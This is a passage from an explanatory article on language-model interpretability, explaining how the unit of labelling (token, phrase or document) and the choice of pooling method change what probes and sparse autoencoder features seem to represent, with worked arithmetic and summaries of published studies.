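# How the unit of labelling, from token to document, shapes what model features seem to represent

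## What is a concept dataset, and what can it show about a feature?

A concept dataset is a set of texts, or parts of texts, that people have labelled for some concept, such as French. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained neural networks, use these datasets to find out what a model's internal numbers represent. A large language model computes long lists of these numbers afresh for every text, and nobody gave them a meaning in advance. To find out what one number represents, researchers commonly run the model on the labelled texts and check whether the number is higher where the concept is present.

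Each label in a concept dataset applies to a unit of text, such as a word, a phrase, a sentence or a whole document. The choice of unit can change what a feature seems to represent. For example, a feature that activates only on French nouns may seem to represent French nouns in a dataset that labels words, but French in general in a dataset that labels documents, even though the model is the same.

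### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a language model processes a text, a program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words that each take up one position in the model. The splits do not follow meaning. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. "Social security" is two tokens although it names one thing, and "Harvard" is one token after a space but is otherwise split into "Har" and "vard".

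The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises every vector. An activation is either the whole vector at one token in one layer or the value of a single feature there. In Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the open model that Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use in *Beyond Token Scale*, the vector for one token at one layer has 4,096 numbers.

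Before the first layer, a token's vector depends only on that token. *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026) describes this starting vector as free of context. Attention then adds context at each position by comparing the current vector with the vectors at that position and earlier ones, turning the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and adding a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current vector. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives a toy example with three tokens, "refund", "order" and "please". The last position puts 30.9 percent of its weight on "refund", 44.0 percent on "order" and 25.1 percent on itself, so about three quarters of the weight at "please" is on other words. In the same way, attention can copy information about the adjectives into the vector at "creature" in "A scared, winged creature", a phrase from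 *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025).

In a standard transformer, the design behind most current language models, no other operation moves information between positions, as *Sightline* (2026) points out. The remaining steps treat each position by itself. (Hybrid models replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which provide another route.)

Labelling tokens is complicated because the activation at one token can also contain information about the text before it. For example, the activation at a full stop that closes a French paragraph can contain the information that the paragraph was French, although the full stop itself is not French. In models that generate text from left to right, an activation cannot contain information from later tokens. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compares tokens that have a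 concept with tokens that lack it. It takes the tokens that lack it only from texts where the concept never occurs, because attention could have carried information about the concept to neighbouring tokens.

### Neurons, latents and probes

A feature is a part of the model's activations that a researcher puts forward as a possible sign of a concept. The simplest candidate is a neuron. Some authors use the word for any single number in the vector. Others, such as Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, keep it for the units of the feed-forward block, the part of a layer that transforms each position separately. A feature can also be a direction, meaning a weighted sum of many numbers in the vector. (The word "feature" itself wanders: Gurnee and colleagues use it for the property of the text, so that for them being French is the feature and the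 neuron responds to it.)

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to name. Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, are an attempt to get around this. An SAE is a small network that takes an activation h, encodes it as a much longer list z in which most entries are zero, and rebuilds the activation from z as closely as it can. Each entry of z is a latent. *Latent Terms* (2026) gives the usual training objective, which the SAE has to make small:

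loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here ĥ is the rebuilt activation, and the first term measures how far it is from the original. The second term adds up the sizes of the latents and keeps most of them at zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The dictionaries of Wang and colleagues have 65,536 latents, of which 128 on average may be active for one input. Training uses no labels, so someone has to find out afterwards what each latent responds to. Standard SAEs for language models also learn from the activations of individual tokens, so their unit is the token even before anyone labels a text.

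A probe starts from the labels instead. It is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a label from activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and predicts that the label applies if the sum passes a threshold. The weights define a direction in activation space. Gurnee and colleagues restrict their probes to k neurons, and with k = 1, they look for the single neuron that best predicts the label.

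In early probing studies, the vector and the label covered the same stretch of text. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to work from 2015 on static word embeddings, which have one vector per word, and to later work on sentence embeddings, which have one vector per sentence. Transformers produce one vector per token at each layer, so when a label covers more than one token, researchers have to decide how to match it to the token vectors.

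### One passage, labelled three ways

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, define a concept as a semantic category that attaches to "each input (or its components)". This definition allows the label unit, the stretch of text to which one label belongs, to vary. Two of their datasets label each word by its part of speech or the kind of name it belongs to, while the others, such as a collection of news items sorted by topic, give each text a single label.

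In this example, the concept is French and the passage is "She shut the door and said bonne nuit to the cat." We assume that each word and the full stop is one token, so the passage has twelve tokens.

| Label unit | What receives a label | Label for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Token | each of the twelve tokens | yes for "bonne" and "nuit", no for the other ten |
| Phrase | "bonne nuit" | yes, once |
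| Whole passage | the twelve tokens together | yes if the question is "does it contain French?", no if it is "is it written in French?" |

The last row shows that labelling a larger unit can require an extra decision. Someone who labels passages must decide how much French makes a passage French, which doesn't come up when labelling tokens. Two datasets with the same concept name may use different thresholds.

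A researcher has to choose the unit to label, the tokens at which to read the activation, and the unit on which to score success. With one label for the whole passage, the researcher could read the activation at the last token, or read it at all twelve tokens and average the results into one vector (combining activations like this is called pooling). The score may count passages sorted correctly or tokens picked out correctly inside each passage. "Token-level" can refer to any of these three choices, so a reader should check which one it refers to in a given paper.

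Goldberg and colleagues separate these choices unusually well. They label tokens, then read the concept from a random token, the last token, the average over tokens, a summary vector for the whole text, or the few tokens with the highest activations. They score two tasks, detection (deciding whether a sample contains the concept) and localization (finding the region that contains it). Their detection task uses token labels but is scored on whole samples, so the unit of labelling can differ from the unit of scoring.

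Suppose a feature is active only on French nouns. In the passage above, it is active on "nuit" but not on "bonne". If we label and score each token separately, the feature detects only one of the two French tokens, which is poor for a French detector. If we give the whole passage one label ("contains French") and use the feature's highest activation as the score, it classifies the passage correctly. It will also classify almost every longer French text correctly, because nearly all of them contain a noun. A researcher who saw only the passage-level results could reasonably name the feature "French".

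The researcher would have been wrong about the concept's breadth, or how much it covers. French is broader than French nouns. Breadth is separate from all three choices. For example, one can label single tokens as French, or label whole documents by whether they contain a French noun. Breadth and label unit are easy to confuse because datasets usually label broad concepts, such as languages and topics, by document, and narrower ones, such as parts of speech, by word. Comparing a part-of-speech dataset with a news-topic dataset therefore changes both the breadth and the label unit.

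### What researchers report

This work produces three kinds of result. The oldest is probe accuracy, the share of examples outside the training set that a probe labels correctly, or a related measure that accounts for missed cases and false alarms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and found many kinds of information in activations, including syntactic categories and sentence length.

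A feature description says in ordinary language what a feature responds to, for example "legal clauses". In the usual procedure, as Feldhus and Kopf describe it, researchers collect the text fragments on which the feature is most active and ask a language model to name what they have in common. To test the description, they give it to another model, which either predicts the feature's activation at every token or makes a yes-or-no decision about a given text. This procedure also has a unit for the evidence and a unit for the score, although researchers may not use the word "label".

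Fereidouni and colleagues use a more recent measure, the separability score. They collect a neuron's activations separately for each concept in a dataset and measure how far apart the resulting distributions lie, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for a pair of concepts, such as sports news and business news, is 0 if the neuron's activations are distributed identically on both, and 1 if their ranges don't overlap. Computing the score doesn't require training a classifier, but researchers still have to decide which activations count as belonging to "sports".

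### Correlation, tracking and use

If a feature scores high on any of these measures, we might say that it "represents French". That claim can mean at least three things, each of which needs different evidence.

The weakest reading is that the feature correlates with the label, meaning that its activation on this dataset differs where the label is French. A concept dataset can establish this by itself. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the example of refusal, where a model declines a request. If researchers label prompts by whether the model refused, and the activations at some layer predict the label, they can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not yet that the model represents refusal there. Even a claim of correlation is incomplete without the three choices, because a feature could correlate with French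 across passages but not across tokens.

A stronger reading is that the feature tracks the concept across different wordings. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with backtracking, which means dropping one plan for another during a chain of reasoning. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" expresses backtracking without using the word "wait", while "Please wait by the entrance" uses the word but involves no backtracking. A feature for the concept should be active only on the first sentence, and a feature for the word only on the second. In a dataset where "wait" and backtracking always occur together, both features could correlate equally well with the label. Probes have the same problem. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can reach high performance by memorising word identities.

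Labelled examples can support this stronger reading, but only if the dataset contains the right ones. Joshi and colleagues point out that testing whether sentiment varies independently of topic requires cases in which one changes and the other doesn't. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, grade the evidence for feature descriptions along similar lines. A description that rests on selected activating examples has weak support. The support is stronger if the description predicts activations on unseen examples with and without the concept, and stronger still if it holds up on hard negatives, which are texts that closely resemble the concept but lack it. They add that the test must fit the claim. For example, changing the words is a fair test of a feature said to represent a grammatical contrast, but not of one said to represent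 a particular word.

The strongest reading is that the model uses the feature. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, makes use one of three criteria for representation. The activations must bear information about a property, the model must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the activations to get the property wrong. The last criterion sounds odd until one looks at Harding's example. A model that judges whether sentences are grammatical rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher proposes that it took "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if something inside the model can stand for "verb" and do so mistakenly. (The units differ here as well. The property belongs to one word, the verdict belongs to the sentence, and the classifier reads the activation at the first token.)

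A concept dataset cannot by itself show that a model uses a feature, however carefully researchers choose the examples and the label unit. The basic reason, according to Belinkov, is that the probe and the model are trained separately, and the probe's score doesn't measure how the model produces its output. Joshi and colleagues observe that an earlier layer might encode a different concept that affects both the activation and the behaviour. To learn whether the model uses a feature, researchers have to intervene, for instance by setting the feature to zero and checking how the output changes.

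Interventions can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues show this with a model whose activation has three numbers, adapting a 2024 argument by Makelov and colleagues. The model outputs the sum of the second and third numbers, so the first has no effect. On text A the activation is (2, 0, 1) and on text B it is (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. An experimenter picks the direction that mixes the first two numbers equally and copies A's value along that direction into B. B's activation becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output becomes 1, the same as A's. The edit worked because it used the difference in the first number to change the second, which was zero on both texts. It didn't change the third number, which causes the difference in output when there is no intervention. In a concept dataset made of texts like A and B, the first number would have had a perfect score.

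## How is a label on a whole text matched to activations on single tokens?

A news report of 100 tokens may have a single label, such as "sports", but a feature has 100 activations on it, one for each token. One way to match them is to copy the label to every token, so that even "the" is labelled "sports". The other is pooling, which turns the 100 activations into one value for the text. The same feature can look like a good detector under one pooling method and a poor one under another.

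### Four ways to pool

Suppose a text has n tokens, and call a feature's activations on them a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. The four usual formulas are:

mean = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n

maximum = the largest of a₁, a₂, …, aₙ

last token = aₙ

attention-weighted = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

The weights in the attention formula are positive and add up to one. The weight of token i is

wᵢ = exp(q·hᵢ) / (exp(q·h₁) + … + exp(q·hₙ))

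where hᵢ is the model's whole activation vector at token i and q is a vector that researchers fit on labelled texts. The product q·hᵢ is a weighted sum of the numbers in hᵢ, and the tokens where it is highest get the largest weights.

The mean activation counts every token equally, so it suits a concept that is present across much of the text, even faintly, such as being written in French. The maximum depends on a single token, so it suits a concept that shows strongly in one place, such as an insult in a polite letter.

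Last-token pooling relies on the model having gathered the relevant information at the last position. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) probes that position because it can draw on everything before it. But the model uses the last position to predict the next token, and may not represent every earlier concept there. The results can also reflect which token comes last rather than the concept being labelled. In one of the paper's datasets, a latent that responds mainly to punctuation separated texts by people from texts by ChatGPT with an AUC of 0.82 (AUC is the chance that a random text with the label scores higher than a random text without it). The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space.

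Attention-weighted pooling learns how much weight to give each token. If q is all zeros, every weight is 1/n and the result is the mean. If q is a large multiple of the feature's own direction, almost all the weight falls on the token with the highest activation, and the result is close to the maximum. The drawback is that q is a second vector to fit from the same labels.

A probe's result can also depend on whether one pools the token vectors or their scores. The mean gives the same result either way, because a weighted sum of averages equals the average of the weighted sums, but the maximum can give different results. Suppose a text has two tokens with the vectors (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the probe subtracts the second number from the first. The tokens score 3 and −3, so the maximum score is 3. Taking the maximum of each number separately gives the vector (3, 3), which occurs at neither token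 and scores 0.

### One strong activation or many weak ones

In this example, a text has 100 tokens. Latent A activates at 10 on one token and 0 on the rest, while latent B activates at 0.2 on all of them.

| Pooling | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Maximum | 10 | 0.2 |
| Last token | 0, unless the active token comes last | 0.2 |

Taking the mean ranks B above A, while taking the maximum puts A 50 times higher than B. Using only the last token misses A in 99 cases out of 100 if A's active token is equally likely to be at any position.

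None of these rankings shows which latent is the better detector, because that also depends on how the latents activate on texts without the concept. If both are zero on every token of such texts, a mean above 0.05 identifies the concept perfectly with either latent. Dilution hurts detection only when there is noise. Noise is more likely with a probe, whose score usually fluctuates on every token, than with an SAE latent, which is zero on most tokens.

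Suppose A and B are probes, and each token's score includes independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging over 100 tokens reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 0.1. A's single strong token raises the mean by 0.1, only one standard deviation, so texts with the concept will often score below texts without it. The maximum separates these texts clearly, because the highest of 100 noise values is typically about 2.5 and A's strong token scores about 10. For B, the mean rises by 0.2, or two standard deviations, while the maximum rises only from about 2.5 to 2.7, less than half of its own standard deviation. Under these assumptions, the maximum is much better for the concentrated signal and the mean is better for the spread-out one.

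### How often a maximum passes a threshold by chance

The maximum has a weakness of its own, which is that one mistaken token is enough for a false alarm. Suppose a feature exceeds some threshold on a share p of the tokens in texts that lack the concept. The chance that a given token stays below the threshold is 1 − p. If the tokens are independent, the chance that all n of them stay below it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one exceeds it is

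1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A feature that is wrong on one token in a hundred would be wrong on most texts of this length, and on even more if the texts were longer. To keep false alarms to 5 percent of texts, p would have to be about 0.0005, or one token in 1,950.

The independence assumption rarely holds for text, because tokens in one passage share a topic and attention passes information between them, so mistakes tend to cluster. If mistakes always came in runs of ten, the 100 tokens would behave like ten independent blocks, and the chance of a false alarm would fall to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent, with p still at 0.01. The formula also assumes that p is the same for every token. Measuring the false-alarm rate on whole texts is therefore better than calculating it from the rate on tokens.

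The same arithmetic applies to texts that contain the concept. If a feature exceeds the threshold on 40 percent of the tokens that have the concept, and a text has five such tokens, the chance that it exceeds the threshold on at least one of them is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 percent, again assuming independence. A feature can therefore miss most of the tokens that have a concept and still detect most of the texts that contain it.

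### When a few tokens carry most of the evidence

Goldberg and colleagues found this pattern in data that mark where in each sample a concept occurs. Their texts include 8,868 school essays with marked counterclaims and rebuttals, and 2,232 customer reviews of an Apple operating system with a topic for each sentence. They also used 5,427 Reddit comments that express emotions, and had GPT-4o write neutral sentences around them. For images, they used three collections in which annotators had outlined objects or materials. (A token of an image is a small patch of it.)

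For each concept, they trained a linear classifier on single tokens, scored every token with it and pooled the scores. They then chose the layer and the threshold separately for each concept and each kind of pooling, using validation data, so no method had to work with settings tuned for another. They measured success by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged samples that have the concept) and recall (the share of samples with the concept that the method flags):

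F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These are the F1 scores for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a model that processes both text and images:

| Dataset | Random token | Last token | Mean | CLS | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (images) | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces (images) | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pascal (images) | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
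| PERSUADE (essays) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan (reviews) | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions (comments) | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

CLS is an extra token that some models use to summarise the whole input. The text models have no such token, so Goldberg and colleagues averaged the token vectors and trained a separate classifier on the averages.

Max pooling scored highest on all six datasets, 6 to 16 points ahead of the next-best pooling method. Across several models and ways of finding the concept's direction, it had the highest average in 47 of 48 comparisons. On the essays, the last token did no better than a random token. This may not be a fair test of last-token pooling, because the classifier was trained on tokens from throughout the text. Information that the model has carried to the end may lie along a different direction, which a probe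 trained on last tokens could find.

To see why the maximum did so well, Goldberg and colleagues measured the share of tokens with a concept that score above the 98th percentile of tokens from samples without it. On the OpenSurfaces images, this share grew through the early layers but never rose above about 0.4 on average. It was generally lower on text. Most tokens with a concept therefore score in the same range as tokens without it, but most of the OpenSurfaces images with a concept contain at least one token above the 98th percentile.

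They also tested how strict the threshold should be. They kept the maximum but moved the threshold so that a chosen share of the concept's own tokens exceeded it. For most concepts, F1 was highest when that share was only 5 to 10 percent, and it declined as they let in more. This seems wasteful, since it ignores at least nine in ten of the tokens that have the concept. The formula above shows how it can pay off. Take texts of 200 tokens, where those with the concept have ten tokens of it. Suppose a strict threshold admits 10 percent of the concept's tokens and 0.05 percent of the others. It then finds about 65 percent of the texts with the concept and flags about 10 percent of those without. Suppose a loose threshold admits 50 percent and 2 percent. It finds nearly every text with the concept, but it also flags 98 percent of the texts without it. (These rates are invented for the example.)

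Goldberg and colleagues attribute the pattern to attention. Some attention heads, the units within a layer that compare tokens and copy information between them, compare tokens by how strongly they show a concept and then add more of that concept to them. Tokens that already show the concept strongly draw mostly on other such tokens, so the gap between them and the rest can grow from layer to layer. The researchers found some causal evidence for this. In 80 of 83 cases, removing such heads shrank the gap between the top 5 percent of tokens and the middle of the distribution more than removing random heads did.

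The advantage of the maximum nearly disappeared when Goldberg and colleagues used SAE latents in place of trained directions. The mean and the maximum scored 0.579 and 0.578 on COCO, 0.417 and 0.428 on the essays, and 0.631 each on the reviews. The strictness of the threshold also made little difference. They suggest that the sparsity penalty in SAE training suppresses weak activations and also shrinks strong ones, which reduces the contrast between them. A simpler reason may also contribute. If a latent is exactly zero on nearly all texts without the concept, what matters is whether it was active at all, and the mean shows this as well as the maximum does because both are above zero on the same texts.

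### Why a benchmark chose the mean

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) also compared mean and maximum pooling for *SAEBench*, a set of tests for comparing SAEs, and chose the mean. In the relevant test, they run an SAE on texts cut to 128 tokens and pool each latent over the text. They then keep the few latents whose pooled values differ most, on average, between texts with and without the concept, and train a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on them. The 35 yes-or-no tasks use biographies labelled by profession, product reviews, parliamentary speeches in several languages, computer code and news articles. They report "slightly higher accuracy" with the mean than with the maximum, but give no figures.

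The best-supported explanation for the apparent contradiction with Goldberg and colleagues' main result is that SAEBench tests SAE latents. Goldberg and colleagues also found almost no difference when they used SAE latents. One study found a slight lead for the mean and the other a near tie, which is hardly a conflict. The explanation isn't proven, because Goldberg and colleagues' SAE experiment also differed from their main one in its models and in using one fixed layer for each.

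Another possible reason is that the two studies use different kinds of concept. The concepts in SAEBench mostly apply to whole texts. A speech in German is German from the first token to the last, and news about sport usually mentions sport throughout. In their main experiments, Goldberg and colleagues use concepts that occupy part of a sample, and they picked two of their image collections for that reason. The example with noise shows that this difference alone could reverse the ranking, but neither study compares short-span and text-wide concepts while keeping everything else the same. The division between the two kinds is also rough, since a single word such as "nurse" can reveal the profession in a biography.

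Another dataset from Goldberg and colleagues contains sarcastic tweets embedded in neutral text by GPT-4o, along with sincere versions. The maximum performed best in only one of eight comparisons, and with Llama's trained directions the last token scored 0.905, against 0.708 for a random token. The researchers suspect artefacts of the synthetic data but did not establish the cause. GPT-4o wrote the sincere posts in full, while every sarcastic post contains an original tweet, so the two groups could differ in style well beyond the marked span. That would add a signal across the whole text to the local one, which would favour the mean and the last token.

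SAEBench trains a classifier on the pooled values, whereas Goldberg and colleagues only set a threshold on them, and this difference could also matter. It can't explain much when the classifier uses a single latent, the case Karvonen and colleagues focus on, because a logistic regression on one number amounts to a threshold on that number. With many inputs, training after pooling can make a real difference. The text rows of the table above allow a test, because the "mean" and "CLS" columns both come from averages over tokens, but the classifier learned from single tokens for the mean and from the averages themselves for CLS. Training on the averages added 4 to 7 points with Llama. With Qwen3-Embedding-4B, the other text model, the gain ranged from almost nothing on the essays to about 6 points on the comments. The mean therefore did poorly partly because a classifier trained on single tokens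 was applied to an average of tokens. But the maximum still led by at least 6 points on all three text datasets with either model.

### When only one method gets to see every token

The choice of pooling can also distort a comparison between SAEs and simpler probes. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether probes work better on SAE latents than on the model's ordinary activations. They found no consistent benefit on 113 datasets, or under several difficult conditions such as scarce data and partly wrong labels. Their main experiments used only the last token's activations. Bricken and colleagues, who took each latent's maximum over all tokens, had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed probes on ordinary activations.

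For their baseline, Bricken and colleagues also took a maximum, but separately for each number in the model's activation vector. As in the example with (3, 3), this can produce a vector that doesn't occur at any token. Taking the maximum makes sense for a single latent, which often has a meaning of its own, but there is little reason to expect a single number in the model's vector to have one. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this pooling works poorly, so the baseline was too easy to beat.

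They therefore tested SAE probes with 128 latents on 60 randomly chosen datasets. As a stronger baseline, they trained attention-pooled probes on the ordinary activations, using one vector to weight the tokens and another to score them. When either side had several methods, they picked the one that did best on validation data, then compared the two sides on test data.

| SAE probes | Probes on ordinary activations | Datasets on which the SAE won |
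|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum | Last token | 19.6% |
| Maximum or last token | Attention-weighted or last token | 8.7% |

The SAE's share of wins is nine times as large in the second row as in the first, but in the second row only the SAE probes have access to the rest of the text. When the ordinary probes have access too, more than half of the SAE's wins disappear. A reader who saw only the second row could therefore credit the SAE with an advantage that came largely from pooling.

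The SAE still wins more often in the last row than in the first, but the difference may not mean much because the counts are probably small. The three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, but none matches a whole number of wins out of 60. The last row also doesn't isolate the effect of pooling, because the SAE probes used a fixed maximum while the ordinary probes could learn their weights.

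### Choosing a pooling with few examples

A researcher with plenty of labelled texts can try every kind of pooling and keep whichever does best on validation data, but one with only three positive examples may have none to spare for validation and would then have to choose in advance. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied this situation using spam emails and a language model's dishonest answers. They combined three types of probe with four kinds of pooling (mean, maximum, last token and softmax) and added an attention probe, for 13 methods in total.

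Softmax pooling is a weighted average like attention pooling, but it computes the weights from the activations themselves, so there is no q to learn. In the 100-token example, latent A's active token gets a weight of e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 99), or 0.996, so the pooled value is 9.96, close to the maximum of 10. If the same token had an activation of 2, its weight would be 0.07 and the pooled value would be 0.14, which is below latent B's 0.2. Softmax pooling can therefore behave more like the maximum for features with large activations and more like the mean for features with small ones.

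Tyagi and Heimersheim's main finding is that, with 1 to 10 positives, using all the available negatives (1,750 emails or 340 answers) gave a higher AUC than using equal numbers of positives and negatives. The gain, averaged over the five probes with the highest AUC on each task, was 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. Because these figures are averages across probes, they don't show which pooling method is best. They also note that the attention probes had a lower AUC on spam when negatives far outnumbered positives. Fitting two vectors from so few positives is probably difficult. But they mention adjusting the training loss for the imbalance only for the linear and SAE probes, which could also explain the difference.

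All of these comparisons change something else along with the pooling. Lamsiyah and colleagues face the same problem in reconciling Kantamneni and colleagues with a 2025 study by Gallifant and colleagues, which found that SAE classifiers beat last-token baselines. Both studies examined pooling, so whether a study examined it can't explain why they disagree. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose a study that would vary the pooling, the selection of features, the fit between representation and task, and the capacity of the classifier, while keeping the model, layer, data split, number of labels and amount of tuning the same. They add that finding the cause of a difference requires varying one factor while controlling the others, which for pooling means changing only the formula. Testing whether the spread of a concept determines which formula works best would also require texts that include both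 concepts confined to a few tokens and concepts that run through the whole text.

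## What do probes find when words, phrases or whole documents are labelled?

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues used labels for words, phrases and whole documents to probe the same seven Pythia models, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained probes for more than 100 properties of text, in ten collections. Each probe used a limited number of neurons from the feed-forward block of one layer. Averaged over models and properties, the best single neuron reached an F1 of about 0.83 and the best eight about 0.90, compared with 0.57 for a random neuron.

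| Label unit | Examples | Length of text | Activation given to the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | verb, past tense | 512 tokens | the labelled token |
| Phrase | "social security", "prime factors" | 24 tokens | the last token |
| Sequence | French, Go code, patents | 512 tokens | the mean over the tokens |

Token labels make it possible to see exactly where a neuron's activations differ from a grammatical category. In the largest model, a neuron in layer 8 activated on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some other past participles. A neuron in layer 9 activated on most verbs but not on passive ones. Neither neuron matches a standard grammatical category, and we can't tell from the labels whether the model represents such a category across several neurons or groups words differently.

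The phrases were 21 two-word compounds, such as "social security". For each, 2,000 texts ended in the compound, 4,000 ended in its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 ended in its second word preceded by a different word. Many single neurons separated the compound from the other two groups almost perfectly. But when the researchers ran the model on a much wider range of text, the same neurons also activated on many unrelated word sequences. The summed activations of three such neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else observed. The researchers concluded that early layers recognise common phrases through combinations of neurons that each respond to many things.

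For whole sequences, the researchers found neurons, mostly in middle layers, that seemed to respond to only one context. For example, a neuron in layer 6 of the 16-layer Pythia 1B activates on the word "return" only in Go code. They recorded the French neuron's activation at every token to check that it didn't respond only to French nouns. Setting the neuron to zero raised prediction error on French text by 8 percent in the smallest model and by 0.2 percent in the largest, and barely affected other languages. Exactly what the neuron detects remains unclear, because it also activates on French names in text written in other languages.

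### Early layers for phrases, middle layers for contexts?

The label unit, the length of the text and the pooling all changed together, so these results don't establish that the model represents phrases in its early layers and contexts in the middle ones. Averaging over 512 tokens would shrink independent noise by a factor of about 23, which alone could make a context neuron look cleaner than a phrase neuron.

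Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the pooling. The token-by-token recordings and the effect of removing the French neuron both support the existence of neurons specialised for a language. For the early layers, Gurnee and colleagues examined the model's weights, which requires no labelled text. They found large input weights and strongly negative biases, as they would expect if each neuron responded to many phrases, though they acknowledge that these could have another cause.

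Compounds may also appear early because recognising one such as "social security" requires only two adjacent tokens, so a single step of attention can be enough. In the Pythia models, the first feed-forward block receives no information from other tokens, so a compound neuron could occur in the second layer at the earliest.

So French neurons still appear when the unit of labelling changes, but the contrast between overloaded phrase neurons and clean context neurons is less certain. A fairer comparison would label single tokens by language and read activations one token at a time, as was done for the compounds.

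### Words: parts of speech in SAE latents

In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) looked for word-level labels in SAE latents. The labels come from the GUM treebank, a collection of English texts with about 252,000 words and punctuation marks, each tagged with one of 17 parts of speech. The activations come from layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, and the SAE has 131,072 latents.

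A tagged word can consist of several tokens, and Bondielli and colleagues use only the first token's activations. They argue that the word's identity first becomes available there and that averaging over all the tokens could dilute the signal with activations from later ones. The first reason is weak for a model that processes text from left to right. If a tokenizer splits "brusquely" into "brus", "qu" and "ely", the model processes "brus" before it reaches the ending that marks the word as an adverb. The last token might work better for such words, but the study doesn't compare the two.

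For each part of speech, the researchers trained a probe and ranked the latents by their weight in it. They then counted how many of the top latents they needed for at least one to be active on 95 percent of the words with that tag. The answer was 16 for prepositions and similar words, 34 for nouns and 60 for proper nouns. Across all 17 tags they needed 498 different latents, so no tag had a latent to itself that did the whole job. They then trained classifiers to choose among all the tags (macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the separate tags):

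| Input to the classifier | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected SAE latents, layer 30 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Whole activation vector, layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Token vector before the first layer | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The vector in the last row contains no context, yet it predicts the part of speech as well as the latents do. Bondielli and colleagues conclude that word identity plays only a minor role, because accuracy fell to 0.54 when they gave each word form a random tag. This control shows that the probe doesn't just memorise a list of words. But a token's starting vector can reflect how the word is typically used, which would help a probe learn real tags but not random ones. The scores therefore can't show that the latents track a word's role in its sentence. A stricter test would use words such as "drink", which can be a noun or a verb. The researchers do find that the noun and verb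 latents overlap on such pairs.

For most tags, at least one latent in the tag's group was still active on about 95 percent or more of that tag's words in new text. The groups were much less specific to their tags. The researchers measure specificity by dividing the rate at which a group activates on its own tag's words by the sum of the rates for all 17 groups on the same words. A perfectly specific group would score 1 and an unspecific one 0.06, and the average was 0.27. At that value, two or three groups for other tags are typically active on the word as well.

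Token position also confounded the results. In short test sentences such as "I saw the cute cat", some latents that activated on "I" were responding to its position as the first token rather than to the pronoun. When the researchers put "1." in front of the sentence, these activations moved to the number.

When single words were labelled, the layer made little difference, at least for parts of speech. The same procedure selected 530 latents at layer 2, 501 at layer 15 and 498 at layer 30, and the macro F1 rose only from 0.77 to 0.81.

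### Phrases: which token to read

When a phrase is labelled, a probe's result can depend on which token's activation it reads. The activation at "social" can't distinguish "social security" from "social media" unless the earlier text indicates which is coming, but the activation at "security" can reflect both words.

The average can also mislead because a feature that responds to a phrase can have the same average as one that responds to its individual words. Suppose feature C activates only on "security" when it follows "social", with a value of 4, while feature W activates at 2 on either word, regardless of the neighbouring words. Both features average 2 over "social security".

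| Phrase | C: first, last, mean | W: first, last, mean |
|---|---|---|
| social security | 0, 4, **2** | 2, 2, **2** |
| social media | 0, 0, **0** | 2, 0, **1** |
| national security | 0, 0, **0** | 0, 2, **1** |

With a threshold of 1.5 on the mean, both features detect "social security" perfectly, although W responds only to the separate words. The last token shows this, because W has the same value there in "social security" and "national security".

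Probing only certain tokens can also help exclude an unwanted clue. When Gurnee and colleagues probed for people's gender and occupation, they used only the surname tokens, because a first name often reveals gender. This only partly works, since attention can carry information from the first name to the surname.

### Concepts that need several tokens

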